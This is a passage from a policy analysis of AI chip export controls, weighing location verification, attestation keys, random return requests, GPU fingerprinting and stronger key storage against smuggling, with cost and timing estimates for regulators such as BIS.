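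Black-market prices may be the earliest sign of substitution. Nvidia's location software appears to work on the B300 but not on the H200, yet both cost about $110,000 per H100-equivalent in China, so buyers don't seem to pay extra for untrackable chips. If follow-up on missing chips made tracked chips riskier to smuggle, untracked ones should become relatively more expensive. If that price gap later closed while enforcement stayed just as strict, smugglers might have found a cheap way to account for the missing chips.

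## Should identity binding be strengthened early?

By the time regulators see these signs, the chips in question will be in use with whatever protection they had when they left the factory. That is the main reason to strengthen identity binding before anyone is known to have copied a key. The full case rests on four premises:

1. Copying keys will pay while chips sold now are still in use.
2. Manufacturers can't do much to improve a chip's identity binding after they sell it.
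3. Stronger binding costs less than the evasion it prevents.
4. The same money would not prevent more evasion if someone spent it on follow-up, coverage or BIS staff.

A regulator would need all four to justify strong protection on every new chip today, but cheaper steps need less support.

### Whether copied keys will pay in time

One objection is that chips don't stay in use long enough for early strengthening to matter. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI accelerators have a working life of about three years and argue that this limits attacks, because attackers have to start again if designers fix the known weaknesses in each new generation. A chip sold this month, December 2026, would reach the end of that life in December 2029, when most evaders will probably still be able to use older chips or rented computing power instead.

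But three years is closer to how long leading companies keep their chips than to how long the chips remain useful. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and its price in China tripled in the months before June 2026. If the shortage lasts, a chip sold now could still be worth smuggling in 2032. Nvidia also makes millions of chips a year, and a method that works on one chip should work on others of the same model, so the work of starting again with each generation can be spread over many chips.

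A more serious problem is that chips exported before the Chip Security Act's requirement takes effect won't be covered unless their owners enrol them, even if the Act passes this month. A smuggler has no reason to copy a chip's key if nobody pings that chip. Today's keys therefore matter mainly for chips that are in Nvidia's own monitoring programme or that owners enrol later through a firmware update.

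The premise is more plausible for chips sold from 2028 onward, so it is a stronger reason to start design work now than to change the chips Nvidia is already shipping.

### What manufacturers can still fix after sale

The keys in current chips rely on protections that Nvidia built for confidential computing, a feature that protects a customer's data from a compromised operating system or an untrusted cloud provider. In export control, however, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for months. Tee and Happel, citing an Nvidia white paper, point out that the company did not design the feature to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access.

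Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, though they say it is hard to be confident. The chips don't appear to have been tested extremely rigorously. O'Gara and colleagues add that the equipment for examining and altering finished chips is getting cheaper, which could bring such attacks within reach of more groups. But modern chips have smaller features and more layers, which makes it harder for attackers to find the part they want. None of this shows that anyone can extract a key from a B300 cheaply enough to be worthwhile for a smuggler.

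A firmware update can improve some of this protection. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) summarises CSET's comparison of three ways for a chip to sign its replies. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but manufacturers can't add it to chips already in use. CSET recommends the third option, firmware, as a compromise. Better firmware could stop an owner who attacks the chip only through software. But it can't change the circuits that store the key, so a laboratory that could read the old key could probably read its replacement too.

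Manufacturers could also add physical protection outside the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside the AI chip, with an enclosure around both that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and that mass-producing the device and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. But installers would need access to every chip, and an owner who planned to sell chips to a smuggler would be unlikely to grant it.

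The premise therefore holds for the physical protection of keys, but not for the checks around them, which regulators carry out and can improve at any time.

### How long better chips would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that new chips with better security would take at least two years to develop and test, and then more than a year to make up most of the stock. O'Gara and colleagues say significant design changes could take several years to reach production. Work on such chips still seems to be at an early stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) classes software-based delay checks as near-term and hardware versions with strong tamper resistance as still requiring research and development.

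If a designer started now and took two years, the first better-protected chips would arrive around the start of 2029. Suppose that tracking of all new chips begins at the end of 2027 and that the world's computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. This table shows how much of it would then be in chips that regulators track but that have only today's key protection:

| Better-protected chips replace current ones from | Share with today's protection at the end of 2029 | At the end of 2030 |
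|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 24% | 10% |
| Start of 2030 | 84% | 34% |

A one-year delay more than triples the share at the end of 2030, because so many of the chips in use by then will be new. The calculation assumes all production switches to the new design at once, so the real shares would be higher.

### Better checks with existing chips

The quickest improvement is to make attestation part of physical inspections, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. This needs no new chips, and BIS could start with a few machines that the inspector chooses at each site.

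Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. Owners would have to use an established courier, and BIS could lend them replacements from a reserve stock. Each office would need secure storage, intake procedures and staff who can recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. To limit the cost, BIS could begin in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

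The burden on owners would be small. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the owners of 2 million chips already replace about 9,000 each year. A hundred return requests would add about 1% to that work.

The deadline is less strict than it looks. A flight from Shanghai to Singapore takes about five hours, so a smuggler who could quickly find the right chip and get it through customs might return it in time. Doing this repeatedly would be much harder, especially if the chips had gone to several buyers.

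How staff check the returned chip matters more. If they only read the serial number, a relabelled chip will pass, which is a good reason for CSET to have excluded mail-in checks on security grounds. Staff would also need to run attestation on the chip and test its performance.

A genuine chip of the same model would still pass if it held a copied key. To catch it, the regulator needs a way to identify the chip without relying on the key.

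### Fingerprints instead of keys

Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between any two GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel propose using these differences as a fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer runs a test program on it many times and records the results. Later, a trusted server has the chip run the program again and compares the new result with the record.

An evader could easily copy a fixed fingerprint by saving the first answer and sending it again. Tee and Happel therefore start each test with a seed, a number that changes how the program runs. The manufacturer records results for many secret seeds, and the server uses each seed only once, so a saved answer won't pass a later test.

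Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The seed determines which thread (a sequence of instructions) takes part in each unit and how long it waits. The order in which the units reach the counter varies between GPUs, and the program combines the results from all the units into a fingerprint. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error because Nvidia does not publish details of how its chips work.

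They tested it on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, collecting 480 fingerprints at about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. They compared each check with all the recorded fingerprints for the same seed and chose the closest match.

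A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When Tee and Happel used two runs and kept the better match, accuracy rose to 100%. In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints, as the method requires.

These are good results for an early test, but 24 chips is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, each round of checks on a fleet of 2 million chips would wrongly flag 30,000. Tee and Happel expect that larger fleets would need more fingerprints per chip, both for the record and for each check.

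Nobody yet knows how stable the fingerprints are over a chip's life. Tee and Happel want tests after transport and power cycles and across a range of temperatures. Related work gives some encouragement:

- Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022), in *DRAWNAPART*, fingerprinted graphics processors through a web browser. When they swapped the processors of two otherwise identical computers, the fingerprints moved with the processors. Over 24 days, accuracy fell slightly in Chrome but stayed stable in Firefox.
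- Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured delays between a GPU's processing units and its memory. The pattern on one RTX 5090 barely changed during six hours at full load. But they compared GPUs of different models, so their own data do not show that the method can distinguish two of the same model.

Neither study comes close to the several years for which a regulator would need the record to remain valid.

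An evader might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip. Tee and Happel consider this difficult to rule out and recommend repeatedly trying to break the method, ideally with help from chip designers. They also suggest developing many test programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an evader who has defeated the known ones might still fail the next check.

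Recording fingerprints would probably cost little. Weekly checks for five years need 260 seeds. Running each seed eight times, at 2.9 seconds per run, would occupy a chip for about 1 hour 40 minutes, which would cost around $12 at the US rental price of a B300. Recording enough fingerprints for daily checks would cost about $85 per chip.

### Why a 2.9-second test weakens a distance check

Tee and Happel want fingerprints to replace keys in ping-based verification. The server would then measure how long the chip takes to return its fingerprint, which would include both the signal's travel time and the 2.9-second computation.

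This is a problem because distance checks depend on millisecond timing. As *5G CATS* explains, every millisecond of slack in the regulator's time limit lets an evader hide about 100 km of extra fibre. If the computation normally varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the regulator would have to allow for that variation or reject honest chips. An evader could use that allowance to hide about 2,900 km of fibre.

A consistent computation time would not solve the problem, because the evader might shorten the computation. Cutting it by only 1.3% would hide the extra 38 ms or so that a reply from Shanghai to Singapore takes. Tee and Happel warn that an evader could do this by optimising the program or overclocking the chip, which means running it above its standard speed.

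The regulator could instead measure the distance with a short ping and request the fingerprint separately. Alpay and Alpay did something similar when they timed connections from 168 internet measurement points to a rented B200 server and placed it within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They measured the device separately, at about 2.5 seconds per snapshot. They argue that a stand-in can't answer for the real chip because it can't reproduce the chip's fingerprint. But if the two checks are separate, a device in Malaysia could answer the ping and pass the fingerprint request on to the real chip in Shanghai. Both answers would be genuine, and the regulator would wrongly conclude that they came from the same place.

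Fingerprints are therefore more promising for physical checks. When the chip is in front of an inspector or in a US embassy, its location is already known and a 2.9-second test is not a problem. The inspector would have to run the test on a trusted machine with no outside connection. A fingerprint could then expose a genuine chip of the same model that held a copied key, which attestation cannot do.

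The manufacturer has to record the chip's fingerprint before the sale. If owners could register fingerprints later, they could have a substitute recorded as the original.

### Comparing cost and delay

Avellar and Grunewald say random returns and ping-based verification could be in place in about a year. The stronger hardware options take longer, and their developers have not published per-chip costs.

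| Option | Cost | Earliest use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting a powered-on chip at inspections | Extra inspector time | Now, for chips with attestation keys | Copied keys |
| Random return requests | Storage and trained staff at a few US offices | About a year | Copied keys in similar chips |
| Firmware for attested pings | Under $1 million, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers | About a year | Keys extracted in a laboratory |
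| Fingerprints for physical checks | About $12 per chip for 260 seeds, plus research | Unknown | Stability and simulation |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Unpublished | Two to three years | Owners who refuse installation |
| Better key storage in new chips | Unpublished | At least two years | Doesn't protect chips already sold |

*5G CATS* proposes a more ambitious design, which puts a 5G radio, a cryptographic engine and a lock inside the same package as the GPU. The chip can compute only while it holds a short-lived permission, which it renews by passing a location check. If a smuggler kept the chip offline, it would soon stop working. In simulations, genuine reply times varied by only 2.6 ms, and the system rejected every attempt to relay a reply over 300 km of fibre. But the researchers have not built the hardware, and each approved site would need its own 5G cell run by a licensed operator.

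### Whether stronger binding is worth its cost

The cheap measures are easy to justify. Even at $12.5 million a year, a network of landmark servers would cost only about as much as the markup smugglers now earn on 42 B300s.

Stronger hardware is harder to assess without published prices. Suppose better key storage adds $100 to the cost of each chip and the United States requires it on 2 million exported chips a year. The requirement would cost $200 million a year. If it prevented smugglers from diverting 10,000 chips a year, that would be $20,000 per chip, but if it prevented only 500, it would be $400,000. If smugglers never copied keys, the money would be wasted. Even a precise cost would not show whether the requirement is worthwhile, because there is no agreed figure for the harm that one more diverted chip causes.

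Tamper-resistant designs also cause problems after the sale. O'Gara and colleagues note that enclosures make cooling and repairs harder, and that even a low rate of false alarms can disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly disabled its chip each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100, on top of about 450 ordinary failures. These problems affect honest owners, who may buy other companies' chips instead.

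Stronger identity binding would benefit honest owners too. Confidential computing also depends on keys stored in the chip, so protecting those keys better could make cloud customers' data safer. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to improve key storage even if no regulator requires it.

### Whether mandated checks create new points of attack

Critics argue that the checks themselves could make chips less secure. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that ping-based verification would add a network connection to the isolated part of the chip that protects sensitive data. It also warns that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic or manipulate network delays, and cites CSET's estimate that a global system would need between 39 and 500 of these servers.

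The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the same chips run in American government, military and business systems, so a flaw in a required mechanism could expose those systems too. Older chips might keep the flaw for years. The center compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher found a major flaw in the access mechanism a year later, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

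The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that modern GPUs already have attestation functions and that a software update could extend them to location checks. The owner would control the software, which would not read the chip's data or be able to switch the chip off. The bill also states that no kill switch is required, and data centres without internet connections could use audits instead of the software. According to AI Frontiers, advocates also say that location functions are common in consumer devices such as iPhones.

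This answers the Clipper comparison well, because a signed reply to a random number gives nobody access to the chip's data. It is less convincing against R Street's objection. Software that communicates with outside servers can have bugs even if the hardware is unchanged, and a bug in the most protected part of the chip would be serious. The limited interface in Avellar and Grunewald's firmware plan would reduce that risk but could not remove it.

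The objection applies more to remote checks than to identity binding. Neither better key storage nor a fingerprint test at an embassy needs a new network connection. The risk is greatest in designs that can disable a chip, because an attacker who triggered the mechanism could shut down a whole data centre. *5G CATS* replaces the permanent key erasure of an earlier design with temporary permissions, partly because legitimate chips sometimes fail a timing check by chance.

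### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check some people evade can still be valuable if it makes evasion more expensive. This supports introducing location checks soon, but it weakens the case for strengthening keys first. If they are right, regulators can start with imperfect checks and spend their money on whichever weakness smugglers find easiest to exploit.

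At present that is weak follow-up. In the earlier invented example, copying a key cut the probability of detection from 50% to 15%, but only because the regulator investigated every silent chip. Suppose that this 35-point advantage shrinks in proportion as the regulator investigates fewer of them. If *f* is the share of silent chips investigated, copying keys pays when

0.35 × *f* × *L* > $2,000 + *F*/*N*,

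where *L* is the loss from detection, *F* is the cost of developing the method and *N* is the number of chips. With a loss of $300,000, roughly the current markup on a B300, copying keys starts to pay at these levels of follow-up:

| Cost of developing the method | Smuggler with 2,000 chips | Smuggler with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 11% | 4% |
| $100 million | 50% | 11% |
| $500 million | Never | 50% |

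As long as the regulator tolerates silent chips, stronger keys prevent nothing. But if keys are cheap to extract and the shortage continues, investigating even a modest share of silent chips could make copying keys worthwhile. Raising the cost of extraction from $20 million to $500 million would let the regulator investigate up to half of all silent chips before a smuggler with 10,000 chips gained from copying keys.

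For the next few years, money is probably better spent on tracking more chips than on strengthening their keys. On the earlier figures, untracked chips could still make up a quarter of the world's computing power at the end of 2030, while tracked chips with today's key protection could make up 10% if better protection arrives at the start of 2029.

For now, the money is also likely to be better spent on BIS staff. The $200 million in the hardware example would increase the agency's requested budget by 44%. More investigators would help against plain smuggling, decoys and disguised cloud customers, while stronger keys would help only against copied keys.

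But the two kinds of spending don't compete directly, because Congress pays for BIS investigators, while Nvidia and its customers would pay for better key storage. The premise is therefore false for public money today, but that is not a reason for Nvidia to postpone design work.

### What follows if only some of the premises hold

The cheap checks are worth introducing even if smugglers never find it profitable to copy keys, because smugglers have allegedly already used replicas and relabelled servers. Attestation during inspections and random returns would catch many of these. BIS should also ask manufacturers to record fingerprints for a sample of new chips and retest them every few months. If the fingerprints proved stable, manufacturers could record them for all exported chips.

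To find out how well current keys are protected, BIS could pay an independent laboratory to try to extract one, with the details kept confidential. If the laboratory failed after a large and serious effort, BIS could rely more heavily on attested pings and delay requiring stronger hardware. If it succeeded cheaply, BIS should have physical checks in place before it penalises owners for silent chips.

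Stronger key storage is worth designing now, though not yet worth requiring. Designing it takes years and would cost much less than building it into every chip. By around 2028, regulators should know more about the keys, the supply of older chips and their own ability to investigate, and could then decide whether to require it.

The timetable in Huizenga's amendment may be too slow. If the bill passed this month and designers waited for Commerce's two-year assessment of possible improvements, they would start work at the end of 2028, and the first better-protected chips would arrive around the end of 2030. Commerce could avoid most of that delay by publishing its security requirements early, so that designers could meet them in chips still in development.
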